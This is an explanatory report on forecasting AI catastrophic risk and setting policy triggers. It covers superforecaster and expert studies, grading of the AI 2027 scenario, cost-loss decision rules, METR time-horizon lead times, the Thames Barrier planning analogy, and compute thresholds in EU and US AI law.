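Machines matching human intelligence would be major news, but the superforecasters would learn almost nothing from it about extinction risk. They thought it slightly more likely than not by 2040, and on average they considered extinction about as probable with it as without it. The experts would learn a good deal more. The same event can be a good indicator for one person and a useless one for another, because the likelihood ratio depends on each person's beliefs about what would lead to what.

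A high score doesn't guarantee a useful warning either. The deaths of a million people from AI would come too late to serve as an early sign of danger. The experts' highest-scoring question can't be answered until 2070. On average, they found the questions for 2050 and 2070 much more informative than those for 2030, with a mean score of 5.9 percent compared with 0.63 percent. The observations they would learn most from therefore tend to come late, when governments have less time to respond.

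The study also compared its questions with the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones. This is encouraging for the method, but the popular questions were not hard to beat, because people on forecasting sites mostly choose questions whose answers interest them.

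The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. No difference between two questions was statistically significant within either group, and one person's answers could put a question near the top. One superforecaster saw a 0.5 percent chance that AI would block money, votes or movement, but said this would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. That event accounted for half of this person's total risk, which gave the question a score of 25 percent. Three of the others said it wouldn't change their estimate. The preliminary sorting of questions was also weak. The researchers had picked the question about AI purchasing at random from the bottom half, yet the experts ranked it second among the 2030 questions.

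Funders and contacts recommended the experts, and 13 of the 21 interviewed put the risk of extinction above 10 percent. Those who rated the questions gave an average estimate of 17 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for the superforecasters. Since the experts were worried and the superforecasters were sceptical, the results can't show whether expertise or prior belief caused the differences between the groups. Nobody yet knows whether these people would change their minds by as much as they predicted. Between July 2023 and the following spring, two superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk roughly fourfold, perhaps because of events in those months and perhaps because a follow-up survey made them think through combinations of events.

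That follow-up also tested how much the signals overlap. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction for each of the 16 possible combinations of outcomes on four top questions. Their average estimate rose by a factor of 6.6 if both the pathogen finding and the million deaths occurred, and by a factor of 10.7 if the other two warnings occurred as well. Four alarming events together would therefore raise the estimate considerably less than four independent ones.

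### Sceptics and the concerned

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work jointly on the question that divides them. The 22 participants, who were superforecasters and experts, debated at length. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for cruxes, which here meant the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their beliefs the most.

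Different observations would change each group's views. According to the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the concerned participants' best questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful behaviour by AI. Theoretical arguments generally didn't persuade the sceptics, but a real demonstration of dangerous capabilities would. One of the leading cruxes was whether a particular set of such capabilities would become apparent by 2030. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't, because AI would have progressed for years without showing capabilities they considered plausible.

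Either answer to a question like this can narrow a disagreement, but only slightly. The typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and the best cruxes could be expected to close only a small part of that gap. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. The disagreement shrank when participants considered longer periods, so part of it was probably about how soon a catastrophe might come. Events before 2030 can do little to settle that part. A government would do better to look for an observation after which both camps would accept the same precaution than to wait for one that brings them to the same forecast, which could take decades.

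### Following one scenario through events

Few scenarios are detailed enough to check against events. AI 2027 is an exception because it gives dated figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own coding and research. During 2027, the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

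The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each quantity, they estimate a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. They then average these paces and use the result to lengthen or shorten the rest of the scenario's timeline.

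In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's final surge begins about 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which puts the surge between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for that gave them a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75 percent. Dividing by 0.75, without adjusting for the slowdown, puts the surge between the summer of 2027 and the end of 2028.

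The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, scores in the scenario rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best real model reached 74.5, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, most of which was growing on schedule. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, because they consider computing power less central than capability. That choice is reasonable, but it changes the headline figure by as much as the July revision did.

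Sometimes progress appeared slower than forecast because the baseline was wrong. METR's time horizon at 80 percent success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. AI's contribution to software research fell behind the forecast mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

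Measuring progress against one scenario also can't show whether a rival forecast was more accurate. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. AI 2027 also predicted too high a score, so the benchmark is weak evidence for choosing between the two forecasts. Revenue is better evidence, because the survey's respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half, while AI 2027's figure for OpenAI was nearly right.

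Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were also on pace, but some deserve little credit. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that a passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Other predictions are hard to grade. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can score a claim of alignment as they would a benchmark result. Some errors also can't be expressed as a pace of progress. The scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real gap between the top American companies looked more like zero to two months. A government counting on the leader having time to slow down would care more about that error than about the average pace.

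The largest weakness is assuming that the pace stays constant. In AI 2027 the surge comes from AI speeding up AI research, so in 2025 a world heading for that surge could look much like one that isn't. The forecasters guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

### The update of November 2026

Their confidence rose sooner than that. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusually deep access to the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps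 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. By that measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect an AI system that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already brought their forecast for automated coding forward by more than a year.

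The new figure measures only how much AI speeds up AI progress, so it doesn't show that every quantity in the 2025 grading had caught up. But the end of the scenario depends on that speedup, and a simple average gave it no more weight than the other quantities.

How much the report should change anyone else's forecast depends on what they already expected. The forecasters' most aggressive model-based distribution had given less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the doubling in pace had obviously been happening. A reader who had already moved their forecast earlier because of the same trend shouldn't move it again by the full amount when METR confirms it.

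A result with a prior chance below 4 percent is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with it and reached no strong conclusion. One of their new methods keeps the old model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match an acceleration of 1.7. The median date for the automated researcher then becomes February 2027, but that date rests on a small share of the simulations from a model that had just predicted poorly. METR's own range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3, so the update should be weaker than if the figure were known to be exactly 1.7.

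The group's simpler extrapolations mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several use figures from Anthropic, including staff members' estimates of their own productivity and the company's ratings of how much research it has automated. Because these extrapolations share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods. Outsiders can't check much of the underlying evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

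Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from different data. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers a machine can check, while real research is messier. The slower growth fits a scenario in which test scores rise sharply but laboratories speed up only modestly. However, it is less decisive than it looks, because researchers may give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even if AI was contributing more.

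Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail than OpenAI, whereas the November update relies heavily on a report about Anthropic alone. Both accounts could be right about the companies they describe. It would help to have Anthropic's success rate on its own everyday research tasks, sorted by length and difficulty and measured the same way as OpenAI's. If AI is nearly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, that rate should be well above OpenAI's or climbing much faster. If Naam is right about real work in general, it should look about the same as OpenAI's.

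## At what level should a trigger be set?

The official's signal has raised the probability of the fast scenario from 25 to 57 percent. Whether she should now act depends on what the precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. Weather forecasters have studied this kind of choice since the early twentieth century, and aid agencies that release money when a flood is forecast face it too.

### The cost-loss rule

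Suppose a highway authority can grit a road at a cost C. If it leaves the road alone and ice forms, it suffers a loss L. Gritting costs C whatever the weather does, while doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of ice. Gritting is cheaper when C is less than pL, which means when

p > C/L

Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The user should then act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10 percent. When the forecast is just above 10 percent, about nine in ten precautions will prove unnecessary, but taking them still costs less in the long run than bearing the losses.

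Suppose the fast scenario would cause a loss of $50 billion unless the official acts, the slow one would cause no loss, and acting costs $20 billion. Under the rule, she should act if her estimate of the fast scenario's probability is above 20/50, or 40 percent. If the signal appears, her estimate is 57 percent, so she should act. If the year ends without it, her estimate falls to 8 percent and she should do nothing.

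The same figures give the value of the indicator. Without it, she would not act, because acting costs 20 and the average loss from not acting is 12.5 (25 percent of 50). With it, she has a 35 percent chance of seeing the signal and spending 20, which adds 7 to her expected cost. There is also a 5 percent chance that the fast scenario unfolds without the signal and she loses 50, which adds 2.5. Her expected cost is now 9.5, so the indicator is worth 3, and she should pay no more than that to have it measured. A perfect indicator would reduce her expected cost to 5, because she would spend 20 only in the 25 percent of cases where the fast scenario was coming.

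An indicator can be good evidence and still be useless for a decision. If the signal were twice as likely under the slow scenario as she assumed, it would raise her estimate only to 40 percent, which is exactly her threshold for acting. Acting and waiting would then be equally good on average, so the signal couldn't improve her decision. Whether the indicator has any value therefore depends on how likely the signal is under the slow scenario, which is usually her least reliable estimate.

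The indicator's value also depends on the cost of the precaution. The official would take a precaution costing less than about 4 even if the signal failed to appear, and would refuse one costing more than about 29 even if it appeared, so in either case she could ignore the indicator. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, notes that a forecast is most valuable when the ratio of cost to loss equals the ordinary frequency of the event. In the official's case, the precaution would then cost 12.5 and the indicator would be worth about 5.6. Governments should therefore spend most on measurement where they would otherwise find it hardest to decide whether to take a precaution.

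### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the precaution works completely. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the bar rises to C/(eL). When e is 70 percent, the official's bar is 57 percent, which equals her estimate after the signal, so a less effective precaution would not be worth taking on this evidence. An inspection regime that prevented half the loss would be worth adopting only if the probability were at least 80 percent. Officials therefore need evidence about how well their safeguards work as well as about the danger.

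It also assumes that whoever decides can weigh the cost and the loss on the same scale. A company that delays a release pays for the delay, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. In the official's example, a company that expected to bear half the loss would set its bar at 80 percent, and one that expected to bear less than 40 percent would never find the precaution worthwhile, even if the danger were certain. This is a strong argument for having someone other than the developer set the bar.

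People don't agree on a monetary value for some losses, such as human extinction. In the conditional-trees study, the experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 17 percent on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25 percent. If both groups considered extinction 100 times as bad as the cost of some precaution, their threshold for taking it would be 1 percent, and only the experts would want to take it. If they considered extinction 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.1 percent, and both groups would. People with very different forecasts can therefore support the same precaution when the stakes are high enough. But a threshold that low makes an indicator nearly useless, because no plausible reading would bring the estimate below it. The precaution should then start immediately, provided that it works and its cost is that small compared with the loss.

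Weather forecasters also have the advantage of repetition. Palmer and Richardson describe users checking after a season of forecasts whether their decisions saved money. An official may face a particular AI danger only once. Her expected cost of 9.5 is an average over many imagined cases, but the actual cost will be 0, 20 or 50. A government that couldn't recover from a loss of 50 would have good reason to act at a probability below 40 percent.

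### False alarms and misses

The official's signal either appears or doesn't, but most indicators are measurements on a scale, so someone has to choose which mark counts as the trigger. Suppose hers is a test score. Under the fast scenario, a model has a 95 percent chance of reaching the low mark, an 80 percent chance of reaching the middle one and a 40 percent chance of reaching the high one. Under the slow scenario, the chances are 50, 20 and 5 percent. Reaching the middle mark is equivalent to her original signal. The table gives the overall probability of each kind of error and the expected cost, first with the loss of 50 and then with a loss of 200.

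| Policy | False alarm | Miss | Expected cost, loss of 50 | Expected cost, loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 75% | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| Act at the low mark | 37.5% | 1.25% | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| Act at the middle mark | 15% | 5% | 9.5 | 17 |
| Act at the high mark | 3.75% | 15% | 10.3 | 32.8 |
| Never act | 0% | 25% | 12.5 | 50 |

Each step down the table reduces false alarms and increases misses. With a loss of 50, the middle mark is best, and acting at the low one is worse than ignoring the test. With a loss of 200, the low mark is best because each miss does much more damage. She would need a better test to reduce both errors at once. Two people who disagree about where to set a threshold may agree about the test and differ only on the size of the loss.

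False alarms can also do harm that the table leaves out, because people who have prepared for several storms that never came may ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the cost-loss model by making compliance depend on how often warnings prove false. They found that forecasters can then do better by setting the warning threshold higher than C/L. Their result is most relevant to AI warnings that people are free to ignore, such as advice to firms to restrict what an agent can access. A regulator that can enforce its orders has less need for a higher threshold, although a legislature might take away its powers after a few expensive mistakes.

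### Risk, capability and compute

The cost-loss bar is a probability of harm, which no test measures directly. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three quantities that a regulator or company could use to define a threshold.

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such levels must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. That is stricter than the cost-loss rule,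 under which an operator could stop as soon as the cost exceeded the benefit.

A capability threshold, like the "if" in Karnofsky's commitments, is an ability that requires the developer to add safeguards once a model has it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, which developers can forecast before training begins. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, and an even less direct guide to risk, which also depends on how many malicious people would use the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter for models that deserve closer attention. They want capability thresholds to trigger most safeguards, and risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

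One proposal is to use a risk model, which traces the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, to work out what level of capability would keep the risk acceptable. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator will accept an added chance of 1 percent a year that someone carries out a biological attack with a model's help, and estimates that ten people a year would try. To stay within 1 percent, a model without safeguards could raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. With safeguards that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts to get help, the limit would be 10 points. The regulator could then require those safeguards once tests suggested an increase above 0.1 points, and forbid release above 10.

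One reason to start from risk is that capability alone doesn't justify setting a threshold at one level rather than a higher or lower one. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and less about how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse a model have no access to it. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once an expensive model is ready, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. A company held to a risk limit can also switch to better safeguards as they become available.

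The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are too poor to support any of this. In the invented example, nobody has good data on how many people a year would try, and if the number were 100 instead of ten, both capability levels would fall by a factor of ten. A company that wanted to release its model could also choose assumptions that kept the estimate low. Koessler and colleagues accept that current estimates are highly unreliable, so they want companies to base the decision mainly on capability thresholds. Companies would use risk estimates to inform their choice of thresholds, but not to determine it.

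Their answer meets only part of the objection, because a bad risk estimate will put the capability threshold in the wrong place. But companies and regulators have to set the threshold somewhere, and if they skip the estimate, they are still guessing about risk without stating their guess. With a written risk model, others can at least challenge specific assumptions, and the company can build the model before it has a product waiting for release. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable, because deciding that means weighing benefits to some people against harm to others.

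*AI risk thresholds*, written by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, recommends that governments adopt interim thresholds now and replace them with measured benchmarks where possible. The interim thresholds would combine a limit on training compute with abilities such as self-replication. The paper notes that regulators in radiology and food safety have also relied on expert consensus where experimental data were scarce. Koessler and colleagues would class the proposed thresholds as capability and compute thresholds rather than risk thresholds, because they don't specify how likely harm is.

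### Acting early enough

Suppose the regulator has settled on a dangerous level of capability. If its safeguards take a year to build, it has to start a year before any model reaches that level. For an indicator that grows at a steady rate, this gives a simple formula. An indicator with doubling time D grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during a lead time T, so the response has to begin at

trigger level = danger level / 2^(T/D)

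Suppose the danger level is a METR time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, and a response takes 12 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times during the response and grows by a factor of eight, so the regulator must start responding when the horizon reaches 20 hours. The table gives the trigger level for four published doubling times. Its last column shows how long the horizon would take to reach 160 hours from 40 hours, or one work week, which is the level METR reportedly measured in November 2026.

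| Doubling time | Source and date | Trigger level | Time from 40 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 49 hours | 14 months |
| 4 months | Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 | 20 hours | 8 months |
| 3.6 months | Faisal, November 2026 | 16 hours | 7 months |
| 89 days | METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026 | 9 hours | 6 months |

If the seven-month pace were right, the regulator would have about two months before it had to begin its response. At any of the faster paces, it is already late, and a response that began in November would be ready four to six months after models reached the danger level.

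The first two trigger levels, horizons of 20 and 49 hours, are also too long to measure reliably. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours with its existing tasks were unreliable. A regulator using either trigger would have done better to choose a lower level that METR could measure well, and accept the greater chance of a false alarm.

Choosing a doubling time requires a forecast, and forecasts of this number have been poor. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about METR's January update, gave a best guess that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps returning to a doubling every seven months. Faisal's figure for November showed no slowdown. An official who had accepted the post's guess would have set the trigger at 49 hours instead of 16 and seen no reason to start.

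The cost-loss rule can help with this choice. If starting late would bring the full loss, the regulator should plan for the fast pace whenever the probability of that pace exceeds the extra cost of starting early divided by the loss. Preparations often cost little compared with the loss, so the regulator will usually need to plan for a faster pace than the one it thinks most likely.

Infrequent testing lowers the trigger further. A regulator that tests models once a year may be relying on a result that is almost 12 months old, so the effective lead time can be nearly two years. With a doubling time of four months, the trigger falls from 20 hours to 2.5, a level GPT-5 had already passed in August 2025. If the regulator instead drafted its rules and trained its inspectors in advance, and needed only six months for the rest, it could raise the trigger from 20 hours to about 57.

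The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which is least likely in the scenarios that worry people most. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time will shrink while the response is under way, so a trigger based on the past rate will come too late.

### London's flood defences

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has used indicators and lead times to plan for rising water in the Thames. London depends on 330 kilometres of walls, banks and gates, and on the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river that close against very high tides. The Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) covers the estuary to the end of the century. The Agency considered one large investment at the start, but concluded that it would be expensive and damage the environment, and might be wasted if the risk rose more slowly than predicted.

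Instead the Agency planned a series of smaller steps, each with a date when the work must be ready and a decision date 10 or 20 years earlier, or sometimes more. For example, a replacement or major upgrade for the barrier had to be in place by 2070, so the government had to choose one by 2050. Two of the leading options required identical work until 2070, so the Agency could put off choosing between them at little cost. In the meantime, it wanted planners to reserve land for the possible sites and engineers to build new walls on foundations strong enough for the walls to be raised later.

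The Agency monitors ten indicators, which it also calls "triggers for change". They include mean sea level, the height of storm tides, the condition of the walls, the value of property at risk and public attitudes to flooding. One of the most useful is the number of times the barrier closes each year. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, which makes the gates more likely to fail when London needs them. The Agency has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Before the average gets that high, it has to raise the walls upstream so that the barrier can stay open on more high tides.

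The Thames Barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but this didn't mean that the estuary had reached the limit. The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), shows that only two other years had more than ten closures, and that there had been no statistically significant increase since the barrier opened. Tidal cycles and weather make the count vary enormously. An official who acted on a single year would have raised a false alarm, while one who waited for a clear trend in the average could have left too little time to build. The Agency keeps its threshold fixed at an average of 50 closures, but acts on a forecast of when the average will reach that level, using projections of ordinary spring tides.

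False alarms count towards the limit too. Operators sometimes close the barrier as a precaution when they aren't sure how high a tide will be. The plan assumes that by 2040 forecasts will be accurate to within 20 centimetres for every high tide. If they aren't, unnecessary closures will bring the average to 50 sooner, and the Agency may have to raise the upstream walls earlier.

The Agency checks its indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. By 2021 it had found that sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911. It also adopted a higher projection of future sea level and recalculated the water levels from which it measures change. Recalculating these levels can by itself move a deadline, even if the sea rises exactly as expected. The new starting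 level was higher for ordinary tides and lower for storm tides, which pointed to earlier work upstream and possibly later work downstream. The Agency kept the planned wall heights and changed only the dates.

The full revision followed in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the deadline for the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040. The Agency moved the trigger for the barrier because it had concluded that planning and approval needed more time. The expected date of the danger hadn't changed, and the new arrangements still didn't have to be ready until 2070. The Agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. AI regulators could easily underestimate lead times too, since most have never built the safeguards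 they would be planning for.

The Agency's job is much easier in other respects. It runs the barrier and has more than a century of tide records, while an AI regulator depends on developers for much of its evidence. The river also changes slowly. Five years between checks is a quarter of a 20-year lead time, and the sea rises by about two centimetres in that time. An AI regulator that needed 12 months to respond would have to test models every three months to keep the same proportion. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon would grow by 68 percent between tests.

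Even the dates set for the Thames may have been too late. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the barrier might need replacing up to two decades early, at a cost of at least £20 billion, as relayed by IET, a British engineering institution. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), which covered the same report, Environment Agency officials had told ministers that the gates were closing more often than anticipated and that a replacement might be necessary between 2050 and 2060. The 2023 plan allows 30 years between decision and completion, so a barrier for 2060 needs a decision by 2030. A barrier for 2050 would have needed one by 2020, and in 2021 the Agency reported that it could find no significant increase in closures.

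## Can training compute decide who needs a licence or owes legal duties?

An AI regulator needs a quantity it can measure before the danger arrives, as the Environment Agency can measure sea level for decades before the sea overtops a wall. Training compute comes closest, and the European Union, California and New York have all written it into law.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Testers can measure a model's capabilities only once it exists, but developers can estimate its training compute earlier, because they reserve chips and plan large training runs well in advance. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain the law's reasoning, note that a developer can therefore know before training ends that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold.

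Compute is also fairly easy for a developer to calculate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that it is typically proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. For language models, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the model trains. Each weight takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

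A large training run is also hard to hide, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP can occupy ten thousand chips for about a month, and a cluster of that size costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of them.

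Finally, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The relationship is strong enough for Epoch AI to estimate the compute used in some undisclosed training runs from benchmark scores. When it tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a frontier model from a small one, but it leaves much doubt near a legal limit. For example, Inflection-2 reportedly used almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. Its successor, Inflection-2.5, performed better, but its developer's statements imply it used only about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

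### Permission and duties

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold may instead have a legal duty to notify someone, run tests or publish information, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The EU, California and New York impose such duties. The United Kingdom tests models by voluntary agreement. China comes closer to licensing, because many companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer generative AI to the public, but that requirement doesn't depend on compute.

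The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required companies to obtain a licence before exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework.

Broader licensing schemes remain proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name compute thresholds. One of Scher's proposals would require licensing or monitoring for training runs starting at 10²² FLOP and prohibit those starting at 10²⁴. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would set these thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Al Ramiah's would prohibit training starting at 10²⁵ FLOP.

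The thousandfold spread shows little agreement on what level of compute is dangerous. Even the highest limit, 10²⁷, may not be lenient. Training Grok 3 had probably used nearly half that much by early 2025, and if the largest runs kept growing at the recent rate of 4.6 times a year, they would have passed the limit about six months later.

### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act's main training-compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against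 theft and attack. A code of practice describes ways to comply.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Technology's Legal Edge explains that this argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Training compute therefore determines whether the developer has to justify an exemption or the Commission has to justify imposing the duties.

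The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, which Parliament or the member states can block.

The Commission has considered changing the compute threshold but apparently hasn't done so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update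 and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, didn't suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the AI Office's recent work without mentioning a new threshold, so 10²⁵ FLOP probably still applied at the start of December.

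The EU can now enforce the duties tied to its compute threshold. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. But in an open letter that Uuk summarises, signatories including several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

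### The American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies training a model above it had to report the training run, their security measures and their safety test results to the federal government. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

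California kept the main compute threshold in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who develops such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a compute test with a revenue test.

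| Rule | Compute test | Revenue test | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ or more | None | Licence to export closed weights | Withdrawn May 2025 |
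| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Published reports and framework, incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million | Published framework, incident reports | From January 2027 |

Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid California's heaviest duties.

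In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with this kind of threshold, partly because small specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ figure but imposes lighter duties. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

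### How many models will the thresholds cover?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing power gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts, with 90 percent confidence, that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. It also forecasts that more models will cross these thresholds each year than the year before.

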